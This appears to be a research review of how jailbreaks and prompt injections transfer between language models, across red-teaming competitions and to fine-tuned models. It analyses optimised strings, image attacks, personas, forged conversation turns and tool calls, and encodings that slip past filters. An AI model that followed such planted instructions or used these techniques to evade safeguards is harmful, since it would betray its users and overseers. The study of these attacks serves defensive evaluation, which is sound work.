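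Meade and colleagues built one of the imitation-trained models by training Llama 2 7B, the base model of Llama 2 7B Chat, on the chat model's answers. The resulting model reliably refused plain harmful requests, but it did not acquire the chat model's resistance to optimised strings and quickly gave way to them.

The contrast may be due more to how thorough the safety training was than to preference training itself. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data by both methods, and the preference-trained version was no harder to attack, though they suspect that the model or the dataset was too small. The robust models in the study also came from developers who had put much more work into safety, in several cases with extensive attacks by human testers.

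### Why images hardly transferred at all

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so attackers can also use images against them. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests, and every image worked on the model it was made for. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision component or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

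Two exceptions involved models that were nearly identical. In the first, the models started from the same components and differed only in some additional training data. An image made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the model it was made for. The second exception was a single model at successive points in its training. An image made at one point still had some effect shortly afterwards, but this faded as training continued. When the model had received three times as much training, the score was about 40 per cent, not far above the 30 per cent without an attack.

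Attack images did not always transfer, even between nearly identical models. Another model began with the same components but was trained in two stages instead of one, and the images did not transfer to it at all. In the first stage, the developers trained only the connector, which passes information from the vision component to the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the connector probably plays a critical role in transfer.

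Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues developed this into a general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). They distinguish attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representations, which are arranged differently in each model. Text is an input that models share, but an image reaches the language model only through a connector specific to that model, so in their view it acts more like direct interference with the representations.

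In the paper's mathematical example, one model turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a fixed list of weights. A second model uses a rotated copy of the same representations and rotates its weights to match, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both models equally. Adding a small δ to the first model's representation changes its output by *w* · δ, but adding the same δ to the second model's representation changes its output by *w* · *Q*δ, where *Q* is the rotation between them. If the rotation is random, the second change is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one. With representations of *H* numbers, its average size is about √(2/(π*H*)) of the first. For *H* = 4,096, a common size for models with eight billion parameters, that is 1.2 per cent.

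In experiments, attacks on inputs transferred between separately trained models more readily than attacks on internal representations. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the image transferred between classifiers, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not. Attacks on the internal representations of language models failed between independently developed models, though they worked between versions fine-tuned from one Llama model. Text strings transferred between vision-language models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had used.

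This also shows that "similar representations" can mean either a similar arrangement of prompts or a number-by-number match. A model and its rotated copy have a mutual nearest-neighbour similarity of exactly 1, because rotation doesn't change which prompts are neighbours. Text attacks would transfer between them perfectly and internal attacks hardly at all. The results for text and images are therefore compatible, since text attacks need only a similar arrangement of prompts, while image attacks need the two models' representations to match number by number. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but the later version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, still calls this geometric alignment "the deciding mechanism".

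Schaeffer and colleagues raised a simpler possibility themselves. A typical optimised string has about 10^100 possible values, while one of their images has about 10^2,000,000. With so many possible images, a search can easily find one that works on only one model. The same may happen on a smaller scale with text. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, 2025) attributes the limited transfer of optimised strings to overfitting to the source model's parameters.

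Attack style therefore accounts for the gap between text and images, and perhaps for part of the gap between personas and strings, but it cannot explain why the same string works on one target and not on another. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a single string could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the target, and tended to do better on models with the same language model inside. Readable text does not guarantee transfer either. Meade and colleagues also tried a search method that produces fluent sentences, and its attacks did just as badly against the preference-trained models.

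### Shared representations or shared gaps

The main rival explanation is based on safety training. NIST gives two reasons why jailbreaks work, conflicting goals and gaps in safety training, and both could apply to separately built models in much the same way, since different developers' safety data may well omit the same unusual kinds of request. Attacks would then transfer because the models share these gaps, even if their representations differ.

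The success of personas fits both explanations. Angell described persona attacks as setting helpfulness against harmlessness and tipping the balance towards helpfulness, which is the explanation from conflicting goals. The weakness of ciphers is harder to explain by shared gaps in safety training. If safety training everywhere contains few encoded requests, ciphers should transfer well. But many models cannot read ciphers properly, so their poor transfer is not strong evidence against shared gaps.

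A member of Angell's audience argued that safety training matters, using the example of a Llama model before and after it learns to refuse. The two versions will represent ordinary text in almost the same way but respond completely differently to harmful requests. Angell answered that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is more convincing. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't answer the counterexample. All 20 models in the study had been through safety training, so the finding that very similar models never show weak transfer wasn't tested on such a pair. The imitation-trained Llama 2 model and its teacher come close to being such a pair, and their resistance to optimised strings differed greatly.

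Research on what happens inside a model during an attack gives some support to both sides. Earlier work identified a *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's representations that makes it refuse. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three properties that correlate strongly with whether optimised strings transfer. One is how much the request activates this pattern without a string attached. This links transfer to refusal itself, not just to how a model represents text in general.

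It is not yet clear whether other attack styles work through the same mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a pattern from one class of jailbreaks and found that it could weaken quite different classes, which suggests a common mechanism. Angell thinks several mechanisms are more likely, with personas relying on something subtler than suppressing refusal. If Angell is right, no single measure of similarity will predict transfer equally well for every style.

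The two explanations can also be combined. A model's representations determine which prompts it processes similarly, and so how far training it to refuse one request generalizes to others. Safety training determines which examples of refusal it learns from. Two models with similar representations and similar safety training would then have similar vulnerabilities, and a difference in either could make their vulnerabilities differ. This would explain why representational similarity predicted transfer among 20 models that all had substantial safety training, and why it fails to do so for models with very different amounts. Researchers could test this by giving several base models several kinds of safety training, in every combination, and checking whether vulnerability profiles are more alike among models with the same base or among those with the same safety training.

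## Transfer between the deployed models of different companies

Angell and colleagues could inspect the internals of the open models they compared. Outsiders can't do this with most leading commercial models, so they collect attacks that succeeded against one company's model and test whether the same attacks work on the others.

### How to read a transfer matrix

A *transfer matrix* has one row for each source model and one column for each target model. Each cell gives the share of the source's successful attacks that also work on the target. The diagonal gives the share that work again when repeated on the source. The matrix below shows percentages for an invented case in which testers tried the same 1,000 attacks on three models, Fir, Oak and Elm. Of these attacks, 20 worked on Fir, 400 on Oak and 400 on Elm.

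| Source | Target: Fir | Target: Oak | Target: Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Oak | 4 | 100 | 40 |
| Elm | 2 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 20 attacks that break Fir, 16 (80 per cent) also break Oak, but those 16 are only 4 per cent of the 400 attacks that break Oak. If *S* is the set of attacks that break the source model and *T* the set that break the target, the transfer rate is |*S* ∩ *T*|/|*S*| from source to target and |*S* ∩ *T*|/|*T*| in the other direction. The ratio between the two rates depends only on how many attacks break each model, so a large gap between them doesn't show that the models fail in very different ways.

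Comparing each cell with the target's overall failure rate reveals shared weak points. Oak fails on 40 per cent of all the attacks but on 80 per cent of those that break Fir, which is twice the rate expected by chance. In the other direction, Fir fails on 4 per cent of the attacks that break Oak, twice its overall rate of 2 per cent. This ratio, the *lift*, is always the same in both directions. Elm has a lift of 1 with both other models, so knowing which attacks break them does not help predict which will break Elm.

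A high lift is good evidence that two models share a weak point only if it is higher than the lift of other, equally robust pairs. A lift above 1 is not enough, because some attacks are strong against almost every model.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a public contest that the security company Gray Swan hosted in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, for prizes worth $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings, such as a clinic where the agent could look up patient records. Participants saw the models only under anonymous names.

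More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in every setting. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat.

Zou, Lin and colleagues then tried attacks that had broken one model on each of the others. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that between 15 and 50 per cent of them transferred. Attacks that had broken the more robust models transferred best. Transfer was also high between models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which the researchers take as evidence of shared weaknesses.

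The Claude pair is the more persuasive example because Claude models were the hardest to break, so a weak target can't explain the high transfer between two of them. Strong attacks could still explain some of it, because the researchers did not adjust the matrix for how strong each model's attacks were in general.

One attack template worked in 58, 50 and 45 per cent of the settings on three Gemini models, and in 33 per cent on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The Gemini models may share a particular weakness to this template, but they could also be more vulnerable overall, and one template is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

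### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's next contest covered only indirect prompt injections, and in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to conceal the attack, as in the missed-deadline case. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

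For the transfer test, the team took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 2,679 attacks, which they replayed once on each of the 13 models and on two others. They skipped attacks that needed images when testing models that cannot read images. The table shows part of the resulting matrix.

| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
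|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks on robust models worked well on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a partner in the research, highlights the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The pattern also holds for some jailbreaks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that templates found on weaker open models do not necessarily work on stronger ones, although transfer did not follow model size exactly.

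Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that beats strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks work on weaker models. That may be true, but the asymmetry alone is poor evidence for it, because a difference in overall robustness is enough to produce the same pattern, as with Fir and Oak.

For example, none of the 276 attacks from Qwen worked on Opus, mostly because attacks rarely work on Opus. About 67 of the replayed attacks, or 2.5 per cent, succeeded against it. At least 22 of those had originally broken Opus itself, and about 18 came from Sonnet. This leaves at most 27 successes among the 2,485 attacks from the other eleven models, a rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, about three of Qwen's attacks would be expected to succeed, so zero is only a little low.

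At least 44 per cent of the attacks that broke Opus also broke Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, nearly three times the 16 per cent for the whole replayed set. These attacks must be unusually strong or come from unusually easy scenarios. Easy scenarios are a real possibility, because participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If those 13 are easy to attack on every model, the scenarios explain part of the transfer.

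Attacks from Sonnet worked on Opus at least 12 per cent of the time, while those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, which were also fairly robust models, worked at most 5 per cent of the time. This is the best sign of a weakness particular to one company's models. However, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 did not pass 10 per cent, so being in the Claude family did not guarantee high transfer.

A model's pattern of vulnerabilities can also be unrelated to its overall robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall attack success rate and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, but attacks on both succeeded more often when the model was operating a computer screen than when it was calling tools (16.2 against 8.9 per cent for Gemini and 1.1 against 0.6 per cent for Opus).

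### What can distort the matrix

Many attacks failed when the team reran them on their source model. Some had probably succeeded by luck the first time, since one success was enough to enter the set. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. With transfer rates of 44 to 81 per cent, attacks from Opus therefore worked on some other models about as reliably as an attack can be expected to work on its own source model. These rates are imprecise, since with 44 attacks tried once each, a measured rate of 60 per cent has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

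Five weaker models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two Nova models, Qwen3 VL and DeepSeek V3.1) supplied 1,460 of the 2,679 replayed attacks, or 54 per cent. A target's overall average therefore mostly measures its resistance to attacks that broke weak models. If every source model counted equally, Opus's rate would rise from 2.5 per cent to about 5 per cent or more.

Participants also reused ideas across models. If someone adapted a successful attack on one model for the next, the successful attacks on the two models would be similar even if few other attacks worked on both. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, so the habits of a few people matter. A more even test would give every model the same attacks, written without reference to any of the models.

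### Attack kinds that families share

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Planting text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, as though the agent had already decided to act, was among the three most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models. Imitating the markers between parts of a conversation was among the leading strategies against GPT and Claude models, while some of the strategies that worked best against the open-weight models did not rank highly overall.

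The strategies differed little in success rate, with the best working in 4.3 per cent of attempts and most of the others in 3 to 4 per cent. An average attempt used four strategies at once, so it is hard to credit a success to any one of them. The preferences of the most skilled attackers of a given model family could easily affect which strategies lead for that family.

The team also looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked widely. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, all written by one participant, that present the situation as a simulation with its own controls. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This shows that models from different companies can share a weakness, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses they share.

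*CounterSteer* (2026) shows a clearer contrast between kinds of attack. It took injections optimised against other models and replayed them on two unrelated open models, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B. Forged conversation turns and forged tool calls made up 90 to 97 per cent of the successes on both. Sixty-two attacks broke both models, far more than expected by chance. Encoded or otherwise disguised instructions were the most common type in the collection, but only about 0.4 per cent of them worked.

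This fits the poor transfer of ciphers between smaller open models. Encoded attacks may be weak only when transferred, since encoded instructions succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time in the 2026 competition, a fairly ordinary rate, when people could fit an attack to its target. Forged turns and tool calls imitate a structure that every agent has to process, which could explain why they transfer so much better.

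### Repeated attempts and newer models

Single-attempt success rates can hide how uneven a model's vulnerabilities are. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong injections, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 38 per cent of the time in ten attempts and more than 99 per cent of the time in a hundred. The much lower observed rate at a hundred attempts suggests that some of the attacker's goals were fairly easy to achieve and others nearly impossible.

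Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a general Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injections, in its *System Card* for two models released in September 2026.

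Results on such benchmarks will become harder to interpret as developers train on similar attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. The company Reflection used jailbreak and injection data from Gray Swan in the safety training of its open model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model trained on a contest's style of attack may resist that style but be less robust to others. If several companies buy data from one supplier, their models' vulnerabilities may also become more similar.

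### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

The research organisation FAR.AI avoided several of these problems by giving every model the same jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built the jailbreaks from 67 components, including 23 ways of presenting the harmful request, additions such as a persona, format changes such as an encoding, and fixed follow-up messages. A program combined components at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester designed 500 more.

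The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. Timm and colleagues screened each jailbreak on a few requests, then tested those that passed on all 72 requests in a domain. They called a jailbreak *universal* if it worked on at least 75 per cent of those requests. The four flagship models in the July 2026 comparison fell into two groups.

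| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm and colleagues estimate that random search would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put the cost for the other two models at $14,000 or more.

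Universal jailbreaks may still exist despite the zero successes. After 1,000 failures, their true share could be about 0.3 per cent, or several hundred thousand of the more than 100 million possible combinations of components. The attacks were also too weak to show where each model is most vulnerable, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have completely different weak points.

For the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues estimated each component's effect by comparing the success rates of jailbreaks with and without it. Some components raised success on both Grok and Gemini across the domains, while others helped only against one model or in one domain. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks rather than copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording. They think the underlying mechanism, rather than the wording, transfers.

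The expert found many more jailbreaks than random search, but both searches tended to do best on the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten combinations of two models and five domains, their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively rather than finding new ones. If so, a simple random test could identify the domains where a model is weak, though it would badly underestimate how often an expert's attacks succeed there.

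However, the correlation is based on only ten points, and both searches used the same components. They also used the same automated judge, which missed 33 per cent of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4 per cent in cyber. This difference would make biology look safer in both searches and so raise the correlation. The correlation is also across broad domains of harm, so it doesn't show that the two searches agree on individual prompts.

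All these jailbreaks were static. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that closed models ranked differently under multi-turn attacks than under single-turn ones, and failed in different ways. The split between the two pairs of models is large enough that it may well hold under multi-turn attacks, but the finer pattern might not.

### Profiles of systems and profiles of models

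FAR.AI tested each product as delivered through the company's API. Companies often add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and a jailbreak has to get past these as well as the model's safety training. FAR.AI's results are therefore profiles of whole systems. Dziemian and colleagues asked the companies to switch such filters off, so their results are closer to profiles of the models themselves.

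A filter can change the shape of a profile as well as its level. If a jailbreak style gets harmful help from the model in a share *m* of attempts, and the filters let through a share *f* of those, the system fails at the rate *m* × *f*. Suppose role-play has an *m* of 60 per cent and an *f* of 10 per cent, while encoding has an *m* of only 10 per cent but an *f* of 90 per cent because the filters cannot read the encoded text. Role-play then works more often against the model alone, but encoding works more often against the whole system, succeeding in 9 per cent of attempts compared with 6 per cent for role-play.

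Two products built on one model can therefore have different profiles. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same model weights, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. Two unrelated models behind similar filters could also look more alike than they are. The competition results for Grok 4 and FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 show how hard it is to combine both kinds of evidence. Grok 4 was among the more robust models against injections, but Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks. The two tests differ in model version, type of attack and treatment of filters, so the contrast cannot be attributed to any one of these.

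Instructions in the prompt also affect whether attacks succeed. The scenarios in *CounterSteer* included two written warnings against following planted instructions. When the researchers removed both, the success rate of replayed attacks rose from 7.0 to 25.4 per cent, with no change to the model.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of Claude Fable 5 couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the advertised model or a lesser one under the same name. Their results could describe a mixture of two models and the rule for switching between them. FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 still helps in judging how well the product resists these jailbreaks, but it is much less useful for predicting how the underlying model would behave without its filters.

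## What fine-tuned models inherit

Suppose the hospital trains Larch Chat 1.0 on medical questions. Training changes the model's weights, so some attacks that worked on the parent may stop working and others may start to work. Whether attacks found on the parent still work on the fine-tune is a separate question from whether fine-tuning adds new weaknesses. The first question matters most when the parent is public and the fine-tune is not, because an attacker can then study the parent for as long as they like. The second matters to the hospital even if nobody has ever attacked the parent.

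### Attacks found on the parent

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight openly released chat models on each of five harmless datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. They call the parent models "pretrained", but all eight had already gone through safety training, so they correspond to Larch Chat 1.0 rather than Larch Base 1. The team then developed attacks on each parent and tried them on the fine-tunes.

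One set of attacks used text strings optimised with the search method that Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Strings made on a fine-tune's parent consistently worked better than strings made on unrelated models. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, also gives figures for a stronger attack that the team developed. On five fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B Chat, prompts made on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded for 54 to 69 per cent of requests, while prompts made on five other models succeeded for at most 4 per cent. One of those other models was Llama 2 13B Chat, a larger model in the same family, so belonging to the same family was not enough for this attack to transfer well.

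The contrast is weaker in the 2026 revision, where the team's attack is even stronger and produces fluent text. Prompts made on other parent models also often succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. Persuasive, readable attacks tend to work on many models regardless of ancestry, as Angell and colleagues found with personas. Ancestry probably matters most for attacks that exploit one model's quirks.

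Tan and colleagues' *transfer success rate* is the share of all attack prompts that succeed on both the parent and the fine-tune. For *N* prompts, it equals |*S* ∩ *T*|/*N*. The transfer rates from the agent competitions instead use |*S*|, the number of prompts that break the source, as the denominator. The difference matters when an attack is weak. If a search finds working prompts for only 28 of 100 requests on the parent, the transfer success rate cannot exceed 28 per cent, even if all of those prompts also break the fine-tune.

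The share of working attacks that carried over is the transfer success rate divided by the success rate on the parent. The table gives this share for the optimised strings on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. All figures are percentages, and those for fine-tunes are averages over the five.

| Parent | Strings that broke the parent | Strings that broke parent and fine-tune | Share carried over | Success of strings made directly on the fine-tune |
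|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47 | 25.0 | 53 | 48.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28 | 11.6 | 41 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 | 24.2 | 36 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63 | 25.2 | 40 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 17.0 | 30 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 | 31.0 | 49 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 41 | 16.2 | 40 | 41.8 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70 | 40.8 | 58 | 68.6 |

An attacker with full access to a fine-tune could break it about as often as its parent, with the two rates never differing by more than two percentage points. But only 30 to 58 per cent of the strings that broke the parent also broke the average fine-tune. Fine-tuning may have moved some weak points while leaving their number about the same. Alternatively, many of the strings may have worked so narrowly that any small change in the weights would stop them, in which case their failure on the fine-tune is weak evidence about its vulnerability profile. Testing the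 strings on copies of the parent with small random changes to the weights would help distinguish these explanations.

Few of the transferred strings exposed new weaknesses. In the first version's tests on Llama 2 7B, 25.6 per cent of the strings broke the average fine-tune, and 24.4 per cent broke both it and the parent. About one string in a hundred therefore failed on the parent but worked on the fine-tune. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning adds no new weaknesses, because the search was optimising against the parent and had already failed to make those strings work there.

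The team's own attack transferred from parent to fine-tune in every setting it tried, with success rates between 52 and 97 per cent across parents with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters. It did not need access to the fine-tune, averaging 69.6 per cent on the Llama 2 7B fine-tunes without querying them and 79.4 per cent when it could. Attacks that Tan and colleagues developed on one fine-tune of Llama 2 7B Chat also transferred to the others with moderate success. An attack developed on the hospital's model could therefore put the bank at risk.

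### Predicting and blocking inherited attacks

The parent's internal representation of a prompt partly predicts whether the prompt will also break the fine-tunes. Tan and colleagues used a *linear classifier*, which predicts success if a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation passes a threshold. They trained it on the outcomes for some fine-tunes and tested it on other fine-tunes of the same parent. Accuracy rose in the deeper layers to about 75 per cent or more, and was 77.4 per cent in the last layer of Llama 2 7B.

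Tan and colleagues conclude that the parent model already encodes what makes an attack transferable before anyone fine-tunes it. But the classifier may simply be detecting how strong each attack is, since a prompt that breaks the parent easily is more likely to keep working after the weights change than one that barely works. Angell and colleagues found that an attack's strength on the source model helps to predict its success even on models from other families. One could test this explanation by comparing the classifier with a prediction based only on how often each prompt works on the parent over repeated responses.

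The team used the same idea to develop a defence. The organisation that fine-tunes a model first alters its copy of the parent with a secret key, so the public parent that an attacker can study differs from the model that was fine-tuned. Average transfer success for the eight parents ranged from 62.6 to 89.0 per cent without a defence and from 16.4 to 33.8 per cent with this one. None of six existing defences brought the figure below 47 per cent for any parent. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, for instance, lowered it only from 69.6 to 66.6 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

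An attacker might guess the key. On three of the parents, the best of ten random guesses gave transfer success rates between 21.6 and 38.1 per cent, depending on the parent and the task. The defence had little effect on ordinary performance. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3 per cent with the defence and 28.3 per cent without it, while the share of valid Python code in one programming test fell from 83.1 to 80.0 per cent.

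These results concern attacks developed on the parent. A fine-tune with a low transfer rate may have as many weak points as its parent, but different ones that these attacks miss. The hospital would still need to test its own model directly.

### A shift in level and a change in shape

The second question, whether fine-tuning adds weaknesses, has two parts. Fine-tuning can change a profile's *level* (how often attacks succeed on average) and its *shape* (which attacks succeed more often than others). The invented rates below, in per cent, show one case of each.

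| Attack style | Larch Chat 1.0 | Hospital's fine-tune | Bank's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Persuasion | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Encoding | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Optimised text strings | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 25 | 45 | 25 |

Every rate in the hospital's model is 20 percentage points higher than in the parent, so the two profiles have the same shape and a correlation of 1. Despite this match, if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three optimised strings has a 66 per cent chance of at least one success against the hospital's model, compared with 27 per cent against the parent. The bank's model has the same average as the parent, but its weak points are in the reverse order and the correlation is −1. An ordinary safety score would show the increased risk in the hospital's model but not the change in the bank's.

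Simple arithmetic separates the two effects. If *d* is the change in one style's success rate and *m* is the average change over all styles, then

*d* = *m* + (*d* − *m*).

The first term is the shift in level, and the second is that style's contribution to the change in shape. For the hospital, *m* is 20 points and the second term is zero for every style. For the bank, *m* is zero and the second term ranges from −30 points for role-play to +30 for optimised strings.

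An attack success rate of 90 per cent cannot rise by 20 points. If fine-tuning weakens a model by one unit on the Rasch model's log-odds scale for every attack style, a rate of 10 per cent rises by 13 points and a rate of 90 per cent by only 6, but the order of the styles stays the same. So a tester should compare the rank order of the styles as well as the sizes of the changes before concluding that fine-tuning has changed a model's weak points.

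### What harmless fine-tuning adds

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and both models became more likely to give harmful responses. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that just 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety, and notes that filters for toxic training data cannot catch such examples.

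In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model had an attack success rate of 75.4 per cent after training on 100 Alpaca examples. The rates for two other aligned versions rose from 0 to 85.7 and 59.6 per cent. Performance on science questions and knowledge of news articles, measured for comparison, declined much less. At rates this high, an attacker hardly needs to know the parent model's weak points, and a vulnerability profile can show little difference between attack styles.

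By contrast, the models that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned, some of them also on Alpaca, still refused almost every plainly worded harmful request. This may be because they trained for only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights). The choice of requests may also matter, since some benchmarks include milder requests, which a slightly weakened model would answer before more harmful ones. The fine-tunes were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, so a check with plain requests would have missed the weaknesses they inherited.

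In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety damage from fine-tuning depends on chance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. With some control runs, this gave 150 saved models. They gave each model 440 plainly worded harmful requests and scored its harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

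The score rose substantially with every combination of model and dataset, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama models after four passes through Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Randomness in the responses explains only part of this gap. With 440 requests, it would typically spread the scores of five equally harmful models over less than 0.05. Scores also varied more across repeated tests of one fine-tuned model than across repeated tests of its parent. If the hospital tested one training run and deployed another with the same data and settings, the safety score could be wrong by several points.

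Models trained with different seeds can differ in their overall level of vulnerability while the shape of their vulnerability profiles stays stable. Chang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.984 between the profiles of models that shared a base model and differed only in their post-training seed. However, they varied the seed of the whole post-training stage, not of a later fine-tune for a particular task.

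To find out what causes the damage, Fraser and colleagues ran controls that kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these did much less harm, and with the Dolly questions the score improved after one pass. New content in the answers therefore seems to cause most of the damage. The control runs also used 4-bit quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, and an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. Neither technique, then, can have raised the score much by itself in this model.

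It is unclear which models the experiments started from, because the paper describes both parents as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions on Hugging Face. If Fraser and colleagues used the base versions, part of the rise came from models learning to follow instructions rather than from losing safety training. It would also make sense, in that case, that a model learned little from its own answers. The variation between seeds is a useful warning whichever versions they used.

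GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its harmfulness score fell after fine-tuning on the same datasets through OpenAI's service. There was a mention of a safety evaluation in the fine-tuning log, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or when the model answers. The hospital might therefore get a different result from a company's fine-tuning service than if it trained an open model itself.

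All these scores pool many kinds of harm, so they show that the overall level shifted but not whether the order of weak points changed. One piece of indirect evidence suggests that rates for different harms would tend to rise together. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models produce different types of harmful responses through one shared mechanism. Harmless fine-tuning on Dolly raised the harmfulness scores of three models to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pruned versions of the same models, with some of the original weights removed, reached only 0.04 to 0.15 after the same training. If fine-tuning acts through a single mechanism, it should affect many kinds of harm at once. But a pooled score could rise by the same amount if one category got much worse and the others hardly changed. A mechanism shared across kinds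 of harm also might not affect role-play and encoding attacks equally.

The benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used could provide the missing comparison. It has 440 requests in 44 categories of harm, and its full version rewrites every request in other styles, including several kinds of persuasion. Running the same prompts on the parent model would show whether the categories and styles rank in the same order there. Each category has only ten requests, so a single response would change its rate by ten percentage points. Averaging over several seeds and several responses would make the rates steadier.

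Results for adapters and quantised models have the same limitation. Tan and colleagues found that their attack carried over to adapter-based fine-tunes about as well as to fully retrained ones, and they also tested models at several levels of quantisation. They measured the overall transfer success rate, so the hospital cannot assume that compressing its model leaves the profile unchanged.

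## How profiles change from one version to the next

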